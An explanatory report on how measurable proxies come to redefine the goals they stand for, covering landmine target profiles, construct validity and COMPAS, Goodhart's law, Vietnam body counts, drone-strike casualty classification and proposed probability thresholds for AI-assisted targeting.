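# How objectives drift toward what a system can measure

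## How a measurable stand-in can replace the goal it stood for

Institutions often have to judge things that no instrument can detect. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an army wants to know whether the person on a path is an enemy soldier. When they hand such a judgment to an automated system, the system has to rely on something it can detect, such as an arrest record or a weight on the ground. The target concept is what the institution set out to find or achieve, as people would have understood it before anyone chose a measure. A proxy is the detectable quantity or pattern that takes its place.

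Proxies are common and usually unavoidable. Their users generally know from the start that a proxy will miss some cases and wrongly include others, and they can keep treating those mismatches as errors for as long as they use it. But the proxy can also gradually come to define the category. When arrest comes to define reoffending, for example, anyone arrested again counts as having reoffended, and a mistaken arrest is no longer recorded as an error. This change is redefinition, which is easy to confuse with ordinary inaccuracy and with the better-known tendency of measures to become less reliable once people try to improve their scores on them.

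### The landmine

A landmine can strike a victim with nobody watching, using very little machinery. Richard Moyes described the general mechanism in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Someone using a rifle or an ordinary bomb decides where and when force should land, whereas someone laying a mine decides only what kind of thing to strike, and the mine applies force whenever its sensors register a match. The set of sensor readings that triggers a weapon is its target profile. Certain torpedoes respond to sound, certain anti-armour munitions to heat and shape, and many landmines to weight.

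The people who design and lay an anti-personnel mine intend it for enemy soldiers, but the mine's spring responds only to pressure. A common target profile is anything that presses on the sensor with more than about 10 kg. For an anti-vehicle mine, which has a larger explosive charge, the figure is about 150 kg. The sensors distinguish a person from a vehicle only by these two thresholds. Moyes calls this a limit of the sensor's "language", because designers who have only a pressure sensor can describe a target only in terms of pressure. They cannot specify "enemy" or "armed", or exempt a wounded soldier whom the law protects from attack, so farmers and cattle fit the target profile as well as soldiers do.

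Richer sensors allow a weapon's target profile to describe the target more closely. A system that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships will react to few other things. But a narrow profile also fails to match a real target that sounds or looks slightly different from what the designers expected. Moyes concludes that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent", and that the gap between intent and performance matters more the longer a weapon stays active and the more things it meets.

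A landmine uses a bad proxy for its target, but the proxy has not redefined the target. When a mine kills a farmer, nobody concludes that the farmer was a soldier. The rules of war try to manage this mismatch. One set of international rules allows certain mines only inside a marked, fenced and monitored perimeter, to keep civilians out.

Article 36 discusses two other examples that come closer to redefinition. Suppose a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, its makers test it only on armoured vehicles, and they then tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. The weapon still responds to engine heat, but its description now names the intended target instead of the proxy. A commander who relies on that description will not foresee that the weapon may also attack civilian lorries. The other example is a weapon that holds its fire when it recognises something protected, such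 as an ambulance with a medical emblem. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A machine that spares only what it recognises reverses that presumption, so civilians have to make themselves recognisable. However, a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire seems manageable to Moyes, because the setting is controlled and aircraft appear on radar in few ways.

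### Constructs, labels and validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty in testing for traits such as proneness to anxiety, because there is no measurement that everyone would accept as the trait itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a trait a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept its users say it measures.

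In one example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That number and the conditions of the study are enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures anxiety proneness needs more evidence, because the scores could have other explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different result. The anxiety explanation is better supported if scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). It also helps if scores are almost unrelated to social class and vocational aim, since a test of ambition should correlate with both.

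Cronbach and Meehl contrast their approach with a simpler policy, which accepts the measuring procedure as "an adequate definition of whatever is to be measured". Under that policy, an animal's hunger is the number of hours since it last ate. A researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will object that two animals can go unfed for the same time and burn very different amounts of energy. The objection makes sense only if "hunger" means something other than "hours since the last meal". If researchers adopt the definition, they can no longer state the objection, even though no one has answered it.

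In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this way of thinking to computer science, where they found that people tend to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing. They treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. Measurements should look plausible (face validity), cover the substance of the construct and nothing else (content), agree with sound existing measures of it (convergent), and not track unrelated things (discriminant). They should also predict relevant facts not used to produce them (predictive), support what is already known about the construct (hypothesis), and have acceptable consequences when people act on them (consequential).

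One example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The documentation from its developer, Northpointe, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This counts false arrests as reoffending and misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other risk scores would probably not reveal this problem, because many of them also rely on arrests and could agree with COMPAS because they share the same flaw.

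In machine learning, the proxy is usually the label, the answer attached to each training example that the model learns to predict. A model trained on arrest labels can predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about crime. The usual accuracy figures will not reveal this error, because they compare the model's output with the same kind of label. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people often take such measurements for ground truth, so that they "end up standing in for the constructs purported to be measured".

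### Error, Goodhart's law, redefinition and a change of policy

Human Rights Watch reported an error in Britain's Universal Credit benefit system, which Jacobs and Wallach retell. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and would lose benefit accordingly. Although the fault was systematic and did real harm, it was a plain error, because "monthly wage" kept its usual meaning and two payslips were enough to show the mistake.

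Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target concept once people or systems optimise for it. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate with the most stable past relationship to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He later described this, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited empirical observation behind it. Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's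 1997 wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

In Goodhart's case, central banks targeted money growth but did not confuse it with inflation. They could see prices rising and knew that the target had failed.

Campbell's law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, describes a second kind of damage. The more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. An American school experiment in Texarkana around 1970 showed both effects. The schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the pupils answers to items on the test. The scores lost their value as a sign of learning, and the teaching got worse.

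Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

- Regressional: anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a range where the old relationship does not hold, as when wind blows harder than an instrument can register and the link between its readings and the damage changes.
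- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that leaves the goal untouched, as when a teacher alters grades.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, exploit the proxy. The standard story, possibly a legend, has colonial authorities in India paying for dead cobras and residents breeding cobras to collect the money.

Some loss is inevitable when a noisy measure stands in for a goal. Suppose the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus random noise. A very high *M* then probably reflects both a high *G* and lucky noise. If *G* and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores two points above average on *M* will on average be only one point above average on *G*. Choosing the top scorer still helps, but less than the score suggests. How much harm is possible depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an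 application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this model and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top values of *M*, and pushing *M* higher does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from Goodhart to Strathern and counts only a few attempts, all recent, to formalise it mathematically.

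A goal can be redefined as its proxy through habit in a records office, without anyone trying to optimise or game the measure. But redefinition and gaming often occur together, because a person whose proxy has failed has a motive to claim that the proxy was the goal all along. The Texarkana contractors argued that the agreed goal had been defined as better scores on that one test, and that they had therefore met it. Most observers found this scandalous, which suggests that they still understood "learning" in its older sense. Goodhart noticed a similar temptation among regulators, who want to show that they met the targets they set and may not intervene when they see others manipulating the outcome.

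There can also be good reasons for a measure to replace the judgment it started from. The Binet scale, an early intelligence test, won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained of the child's stupidity, Cronbach and Meehl took the score as valid, provided the test had been given correctly, and looked for whatever was distorting the child's achievement or the teachers' opinion. They called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way", and compared it to the thermometer's victory over the sense of touch. The case for the intelligence test is weaker, because physics went on to explain why mercury expands with heat, while psychology has no theory of comparable strength for IQ. Still, the comparison shows that saying a category was redefined only describes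 what happened to it, and that whether the change was an improvement needs a separate argument.

Institutions may also change their policy openly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts how New Jersey replaced judges' discretion over pretrial detention with an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. California put a similar proposal, Proposition 25, to a vote, and it failed after advocacy groups raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias. In both states, people knew that the rule for detaining someone was at issue and could oppose it. Liu and colleagues also argue that introducing a predictive model into the way an organisation selects people is typically a change of programme, even when everyone involved sees it as a technical matter of forecasting. If they are right, many policy changes happen without the debate that New Jersey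 and California had.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 50 are fighters in the ordinary sense of the word, leaving aside who counts as a combatant in law. A sensor flags 100 people. It correctly flags 40 fighters, wrongly flags 60 other people, and misses 10 fighters. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Its recall, the share of fighters it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

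If the office that keeps the records starts using "fighter" to mean "person the sensor flagged", recorded precision rises to 100%. The sensor hasn't changed, and nobody in the town has taken up or laid down a weapon, but the records now count 60 civilians as fighters and 10 fighters as civilians. The new figure doesn't measure the sensor's quality, because a device that flagged 100 people at random would also score 100%, even though it would catch only five actual fighters on average.

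Goodhart's law would look different in this town. If the fighters learned what the sensor responds to and avoided it, the next 100 flags might include only 10 of them. Precision would fall to 10%, and anyone who independently checked the flagged people would see the drop.

Records can also drift partway toward what the sensor measures. If investigators look honestly into every flagged person but nobody else, they will find the 60 false alarms but not the 10 fighters the sensor missed. The record will then show 40 fighters in the town, all of them caught.

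| | Investigators check everyone | Investigators check only flagged people | The office takes the flag as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters on record | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms on record | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Missed fighters on record | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded precision | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Recorded recall | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Medical researchers have names for both distortions. The middle column is an extreme case of partial verification bias, which arises when doctors are more likely to confirm a positive test than a negative one. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that leaving the unconfirmed patients out of the calculation overstates sensitivity, the medical term for recall. The right-hand column is an extreme case of what *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls incorporation bias, where the test under study forms part of the standard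 used to judge it. This often happens when the standard is a clinician's diagnosis and the clinician has seen the test result. In the imaginary town, a milder form of this bias would raise recorded precision from 40% to 70% without anyone adopting a new definition, if investigators knew who had been flagged and used the flag to settle half of the 60 wrong cases.

Real studies have made the same mistake. Three studies that helped to establish how American police judge drug impairment used the field sobriety test both as the test being evaluated and as the proof of impairment, according to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*. The accuracies they reported are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about whether the people were impaired. *Dual-low spectral CT pulmonary angiography* compared two ways of scanning lungs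 for clots, one of which showed apparent clots in 53.7% of patients and the other in 38.7%. The only standard was a consensus reading of those same scans, which made the record circular in the same way as the imaginary office's. The researchers recognized this and declined to conclude which method was more accurate.

If the sensor is a learning system and the office's entries become the labels for its next version, that version will learn to predict whom the old sensor would have flagged, and doing so will raise its test scores.

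### Three tests

Someone who works with a system should be able to describe a case in which its proxy is wrong. This is easy for a landmine, which can kill a cow instead of a soldier. It is harder for a score that defines reoffending as a new arrest. If an innocent person is arrested again, the score's prediction counts as correct, and the user has to step outside the definition to explain the error. If people can describe errors only as equipment faults, the proxy has probably replaced the category it stood for.

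Everyone may be able to imagine an error that nobody can prove, because proof takes evidence from outside the system and someone with the standing to present it. Sarah Wysocki, an American fifth-grade teacher, received a low score from a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents thought her excellent. The case comes from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and Jacobs and Wallach use it as evidence that the model failed to agree with other measures of good teaching. Plenty of people could testify that the score was wrong, but school districts used such scores to decide whether to keep teachers, who often had no way to use such testimony to contest the decision. In the town with the sensor, the 10 missed fighters go unnoticed because no investigator ever goes to look at them.

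A redefinition can appear in a written rule or only in how records are filled in. A new rule has a date and a text, and usually an official who has to defend it, as New Jersey's did. A definition in a vendor's technical documentation is also a written rule, though few of the defendants it affects will read it. Redefinition is hardest to detect when the rule still uses the word "fighter" and only the way clerks fill in the entry has changed. The way to detect it is to have people who cannot see the system's output judge a set of old cases by the original meaning, then compare their answers with the record.

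## Who is counted as a combatant: Vietnam and the drone war

An army fighting insurgents is in much the same position as the office in the imaginary town. Its enemies dress like civilians, and the people who record whether a dead man was a fighter usually belong to the army that killed him. Unlike the town, war has a written legal definition of whom soldiers may attack, and anyone can compare the records with it.

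### The legal test

The law of armed conflict forbids soldiers to attack civilians, but civilians lose this protection while they participate directly in hostilities. The Geneva Conventions rely on the idea of direct participation without defining it, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to promote the laws of war, consulted legal experts between 2003 and 2008. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the ICRC's resulting position.

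An act has to meet three conditions to count as direct participation. It must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy property that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation that includes it. The act must also be designed to help one side in the conflict at the expense of the other. A farmer who fires on an army patrol to help the insurgents meets all three conditions. Soldiers may attack him on his way there, while he is shooting and on his way back, but not while he is ploughing the next morning.

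Members of an organised armed group have no such intervals of safety. But Melzer defines membership narrowly, counting only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities.

A camera cannot record a person's role or purpose, and soldiers often have to decide without knowing either. In such cases of doubt, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat the person as a civilian. Melzer's guidance applies the same presumption when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. The guidance does not bind states, and the experts disagreed about parts of it.

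The United States has not ratified the protocol, and for some years the Pentagon rejected the presumption. The 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual said that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Pentagon lawyers reasoned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that fighters would exploit it by mixing with civilians. Several legal scholars called this a plain error. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed itself, and the Manual now requires commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may consider age and sex, but the Manual treats the mere fact that someone is a "military-aged male" as speculative and insufficient.

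In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Meier, a civilian adviser on the law of war to the US Army's senior lawyer, welcomed the revision and argued that American forces already worked this way. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the revision a well-intended mistake that could endanger both civilians and troops. The practical difference between the two editions depends on how much doubt triggers the presumption. Meier writes that no serious commentator thinks any doubt is enough, and the Pentagon stressed in announcing the change that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith reading of what they know. The revision's effect therefore depends largely on what a commander accepts as information about a person.

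### Counting the dead in Vietnam

The American army in Vietnam had the same difficulty long before anyone automated the judgment. In Normandy in 1944, commanders could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how this stopped working in South Vietnam, where the American ground troops who arrived in 1965 found no clear front line and an enemy who could be anywhere. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, the US government gave its commander, General William Westmoreland, a list of goals for the year. Several concerned the security of the population. Another was to wear down the communist forces as fast as they could put men into the field, and Westmoreland believed this had to come first.

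An army has to count the enemy's dead to know whether it is meeting that goal. This led to the body count, which was a valid measure only if each body was an enemy fighter and a large number of dead fighters meant that the war was going well.

Philip Caputo, a Marine officer in Vietnam, recalled in his memoir *A Rumor of War* (1977) that soldiers dealt with the first assumption by a rule of thumb, "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", meaning the Vietcong, the communist forces of the south. The army had much more careful rules for captives. The directive in the ICRC's *United States, Screening of Detainees in Vietnam* described the enemy's forces type by type, down to part-time groups that built fortifications and guarded their own hamlets. Captives from some types of unit automatically became prisoners of war, while those from others did so only if soldiers had caught them in combat or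 in another belligerent act under arms. An interrogator could ask a prisoner about his unit and what he had been doing, but soldiers counting bodies after a firefight could judge only by the bodies and whatever lay near them.

They also had reasons to count generously. According to Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, officers needed high body counts for promotion, and many senior officers set "production quotas" for their units. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts that Kinnard, who became disillusioned with the count, once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Vietcong were getting harder to find. The general answered that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find.

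A commander could raise the body count without killing anyone, by inventing bodies or counting the same one repeatedly. "We might count the same guy five times," the veteran and military analyst Dallas Owens recalled in The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan*. Efforts to raise the count also changed how the army fought and who died. The same article describes commanders who used their own soldiers as bait, or fired so freely that they killed people indiscriminately.

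Kinnard later sent a questionnaire to 173 of the generals who had managed the war, promising them anonymity, according to the bookseller World of Books. The response rate was 64% according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, and 67% according to World of Books. Of those who replied, 61%, or about 70 generals, said the body count was "often inflated". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one who wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" and another who called the scale of the false reporting a blot on the Army's honour.

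Anonymity probably made the generals more candid. But they answered after a war that most of them had come to think the United States should have avoided, and hindsight may have affected their memories. The survey also measures only opinions about the count. Without an independent tally of the dead, it cannot show how much the count was inflated, or how much of the inflation came from recording civilians as enemy fighters and how much from reporting deaths that never happened.

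Daddis, an Army officer when he wrote, calls the usual story that the Army simply measured the war by counting bodies an "inaccurate simplification". War on the Rocks, drawing on his research, reports that Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 measures and that Westmoreland was wary of the body count's accuracy. The worst distortions arose in field units, whose commanders did rely on the body count to measure success.

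If this is right, the target concept survived better at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom. A general who calls a count inflated still has some idea of a true number, so for the generals the body count is mainly a case of Goodhart's law. Caputo's rule of thumb comes closer to redefinition, because it applied to every dead Vietnamese and so no body could prove it wrong. Some soldiers may have repeated it only as a bitter joke, but a unit that followed it reported the same number whether or not its soldiers believed it.

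Even an honest count would not have tested the second assumption. Daddis notes that American commanders, intent on finding and destroying enemy formations, overlooked how much of the Vietcong's strength came from its political organisation in the villages. During Operation Attleboro, on 6 November 1966, the Americans reported 170 enemy casualties for one of their own men killed and 23 wounded. Such a favourable ratio does not show who governed the surrounding hamlets a month later.

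### Military-age men and the drone war

In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane, citing several unnamed officials, reported in *The New York Times* that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. If the report was accurate, the government had replaced a legal test based on people's acts and roles with one based on sex, approximate age and distance from a target, which a drone's camera can detect. It would also have reversed the presumption that people whose status is in doubt are civilians.

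Three years later *The Intercept* published leaked military documents about a special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013 the campaign's air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The military labelled people "enemy killed in action" even when they were not the intended target. The person who leaked the documents said that the label stayed unless later evidence showed that a man had not been a fighter. Someone who dies beside a target may also be a fighter, so the documents do not show how many of the dead were civilians. But they suggest that the military could record people as enemies without first establishing that they were fighters.

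On 1 July 2016 the government published its own account, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. It covered 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 20 January 2009 and the end of 2015. The government estimated that they had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. In a footnote, it denied having the rule that the *Times* had described. It said that men of military age could be non-combatants and that it did not treat every such man near a target as a combatant. It also said that the non-combatant figure included people whom reviewers had too little basis for calling combatants.

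These two accounts describe opposite defaults, and the choice between them can determine how most of the people killed in a strike are classified. Suppose a strike kills ten people: two known fighters, a child and seven unidentified men. The record would show nine combatants and one civilian under the rule the *Times* reported, and two combatants and eight non-combatants under the government's stated rule.

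The difference disappears, however, if reviewers call a man a combatant simply because he was of fighting age and with known fighters. The seven men are then no longer doubtful cases, and the government's rule also gives nine combatants. The denial rules out only automatically counting every such man as a combatant. Officials made a similarly limited statement to reporters, quoted in *U.S. Government Releases Casualty Report, Executive Order, and Presidential Policy Guidance* (2016), when they said there was "no hard and fast rule" that anyone killed within a certain distance of a known combatant was one too. Reviewers could have followed both statements and still given great weight to age, sex and company.

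Outside groups counted many more civilian deaths than the government did. The government reported that these groups' estimates for the same period ranged from 200 to slightly more than 900. The lowest came from the Long War Journal, a website that tracks American counterterrorism, which counted more than 200 in Pakistan and Yemen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated as many as 801, almost seven times the official maximum.

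Civilians made up between 2.4% and 4.7% of the dead, according to the official figures. The lower share is based on 64 non-combatant and 2,581 combatant deaths, and the higher on 116 and 2,372. The two official ranges add up to a total of between 2,436 and 2,697 deaths, which can be compared with the outside estimates.

| Civilian deaths | Source of the number | Share of the official total |
|---|---|---|
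| 64–116 | US government | 2–5% |
| 200 | Lowest outside estimate | 7–8% |
| 801 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism's upper figure | 30–33% |
| 900 | Highest outside estimate, rounded | 33–37% |

The last row gives a civilian share of about a third, but it assumes that everyone counted the same deaths and disagreed only about who was a combatant. If none of the 900 civilians were on the government's list of combatants, the total would be larger and the civilian share would be a little over a quarter.

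The government defended its own numbers by pointing out that its reviewers had drone video, intercepted communications and informants, while outside groups relied mostly on press reports, some of which repeated false claims spread by armed groups. These are real advantages, especially where few independent investigators could go. The outside groups all counted more civilian deaths than the official maximum, which is some evidence that the government undercounted. But they drew on many of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent counts would be.

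Part of the gap may also reflect a different legal definition. In deciding whether someone belonged to an armed group, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence considered whether the person performed functions like those that members of a country's armed forces traditionally perform. National armies employ cooks, clerks and drivers, so someone doing that work for an armed group could meet this standard without having the continuous combat function that Melzer requires. This disagreement is easier to deal with than a hidden default because both definitions are published and lawyers can argue about them.

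In Just Security's *The government's treatment of civilian casualties in counterterrorism operations*, the law professor Marty Lederman saw no reason to doubt that officials were applying their standards in good faith, but he explained that outsiders could not check the result. The government still refused to acknowledge many of the strikes, and it could not reveal much of its evidence about who had died without exposing informants. It also published only a single total covering seven years, so outsiders could not compare strikes before and after President Obama tightened the rules in 2013. The practice that officials described to the *Times* in 2012 might have ended well before the 2016 denial.

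Parsa (2024), in *Targeting in International Law*, recounts how a drone strike in Yemen on 23 January 2013 killed two cousins: Ali al-Qawli, a 34-year-old teacher who worked part-time as a driver, and Salim Jamil, a 20-year-old student. Their passenger was allegedly the bodyguard of an alleged al-Qaeda member. Yemen's interior ministry later cleared the cousins of any connection with him. They were men of military age who died beside a suspect, but evidence of their innocence emerged after their deaths, so even under the rule in the *Times* they should have been counted as civilians. The American summary contains only totals, so readers cannot tell whether they were.

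The leaked documents cannot settle the matter either, because they concern Afghanistan, which the 2016 figures exclude. The available evidence suggests that some American officials and units treated unidentified men as enemies by default, but it does not establish that the government's final count for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia followed that rule.

### The uniform as a visible sign

Parsa disputes the assumption, made so far in this report, that the law had a clear concept of a combatant and that institutions drifted away from it. In his view the legal distinction has always depended on technical means of making fighters visible, and the military uniform was the law's "original, analogue technology of visualisation". He argues that the category of legitimate target is created by knowledge of who the enemy is together with a way of seeing him, and not by legal norms alone. The uniform once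 provided that way of seeing. When insurgents fight in ordinary clothes, the American military builds a substitute from drone video and "pattern-of-life analysis", in which analysts infer people's importance to a network from their movements and contacts.

He illustrates how such a substitute works with an attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. According to a survivor, three vehicles were travelling together so that the passengers could help one another if one broke down. The crew of an American aircraft noticed the drivers signalling with their headlights, and a drone crew in Nevada began to follow them. The drone operator hoped to make out a rifle in the infrared picture, but the camera operator thought it might be only a warm spot where someone had been sitting. When image analysts reported children, the drone operator complained that they were quicker to identify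 children than a rifle. Over nearly five hours, the crew's descriptions of the passengers changed from children to adolescents and then to military-age men. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took this too as a sign that they were Taliban. The attack killed 15 civilians by the US military's count and 23 by local people's count.

The drone crew interpreted each ambiguous detail as support for a suspicion they already had. They were not applying a written rule that men of a certain age were combatants. The military's own figure of 15 civilian deaths shows that the error could still be recognised, because people afterwards judged the victims by something other than the crew's beliefs. They could still use the legal distinction between civilians and combatants, even though the crew had completely failed to apply it.

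This counts against the strongest version of Parsa's thesis, and so does the law on fighters without uniforms. The Geneva Conventions require militia members to wear a distinctive sign recognisable at a distance, but Melzer explains that this requirement governs whether captured fighters qualify as prisoners of war. A fighter who hides among civilians does not become one, and Melzer points out that giving him civilian protection for hiding would defeat the law's purpose. By the same reasoning, a shepherd in a second-hand army jacket is still a civilian. In both cases the law treats the person's status as separate from the visible sign, so the sign cannot define the status.

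Parsa's thesis is much more convincing as a description of practice. Soldiers have always had to decide who was a fighter from what they could see. He cites the political theorist Helen Kinsella's argument that the law's idea of the innocent civilian grew out of assumptions about women and children, while men were treated as the political actors. Counting military-age men as fighters would then be an old habit that drones made easier to apply from a distance.

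As a proxy, a uniform still has a rare advantage over a pattern of behaviour, because the people it classifies have agreed to its meaning. A soldier wears a uniform to be recognised, both sides know what it means, and he can take it off when he leaves the army. A 25-year-old driver in Uruzgan cannot change his age. When he flashes his headlights, he is not signalling to the US Air Force, and he may have no idea that anyone is interpreting the gesture.

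### From doubt to a threshold

The current legal standard for targeting is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith. Programmers have to make such a vague rule precise before a machine can apply it. For this reason, Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a working paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects armies to convert the standard into statistical certainty above a fixed level as they hand parts of the decision to AI systems.

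Vestner considers two of Melzer's three conditions for direct participation in hostilities, the likely harm and the direct causal link, to be objectively observable. The third, that a person acts in order to support one side against the other, depends on intent. A system cannot observe intent, so Vestner thinks armies will probably infer participation from behaviour, using typical scenarios defined in advance. He compares this to "signature strikes", in which American forces attacked people whose activities fitted a profile without knowing who they were. Such a system may be unable to distinguish someone who carries a rifle to guard his goats from someone who carries one for the insurgents.

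Doubt is even easier to turn into a number. An army might decide that 80% certainty that someone is not a civilian amounts to an absence of doubt. Vestner offers that figure only as an example, and argues that the threshold can never be below 50%, since there would then be more uncertainty than certainty. If a system's estimates are accurate, and it gives 100 people a probability of exactly 80%, then 20 of them are civilians. Under the law's present wording, a commander decides whether a doubt is serious. With a fixed threshold, the army decides in advance how many such mistakes it will accept, and records each of these people as a case without doubt.

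The estimates may also be inaccurate, and the threshold does not correct for that. A system can assign a 95% probability that a man's movements match a profile even when the profile is a poor guide to who is fighting. Vestner uses "objective" to mean that a rule is specific and calculable, which does not guarantee that it identifies fighters correctly. A precise number may make this harder to notice.

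Vestner sees potential benefits in the change as well as a loss. Armies that must write down their thresholds could compare them with those of their allies, which might make the law clearer. In principle, critics could also challenge a published figure of 80%, which they cannot do with a commander's unstated sense of what is reasonable. States would have to publish their thresholds for that to happen, though, and Vestner acknowledges that they may prefer to keep the law vague to preserve their freedom of action.

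He also predicts that specifications written for machines will spread to decisions people make without machines, because it is simpler for an army to use one set of definitions throughout. The treaties would keep the words "doubt" and "direct participation", but the meanings of both would become easier to calculate. This kind of redefinition would be the hardest to detect, since no government would have to announce a new rule. However, Vestner bases his forecast on legal reasoning and existing military software, and he offers no measurements of how commanders' decisions have changed.

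### Who has to prove what

Writing for Article 36, Moyes asks why, if officials can classify men as combatants because they died near a target, a weapon should not classify men as targets on the same basis. The law of armed conflict does not explicitly ban using age or sex to identify combatants in wars between states, but he thinks these markers alone would not meet its requirements. He also doubts that any marker could work reliably, because people join and leave armed groups, and wounded soldiers keep the same outward features when they gain protection from attack.

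The reversed presumption that Moyes warns about comes from a seemingly humane proposal by some participants in international talks on autonomous weapons, who suggested giving weapons instructions of the form "strike anything that matches the target profile, unless a protected thing is nearby". He writes that such an exception would leave civilians to make themselves recognisable, and could also put the red cross's own protected status at risk if people learn that the emblem stops an attack. Fighters might then start to display it.

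Adding an exception can only reduce the number of strikes if the target profile stays the same. A weapon that attacks armoured vehicles but spares ambulances is safer than one that attacks armoured vehicles with no exceptions. The danger arises when people use the exception to justify a looser profile, for instance by letting the weapon attack all vehicles because it can recognise ambulances. It would then attack any vehicle, including a family car, unless it recognised the vehicle as exempt. Moyes's objection is therefore strongest as a warning about how commanders and designers are likely to use exceptions. It does not rule out adding them to a profile strict enough to be lawful without them.

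The rule that the *Times* reported has the same structure, with the proof required after death. Its exception for posthumous intelligence would keep the record accurate only if someone looked for that intelligence, and relatives in rural Pakistan or Yemen had little means of presenting it. The value of the 2023 presumption also depends partly on what happens after a strike, because commanders who never learn about their mistakes have no reason to change what they accept as information.

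In 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians the year before, but its count excluded all deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, 2026) found dozens more victims the military had not accounted for. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the department had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Such an assistant can sort incoming reports faster than a person can, but people still have to find witnesses.

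## SKYNET: finding couriers by how their phones travel

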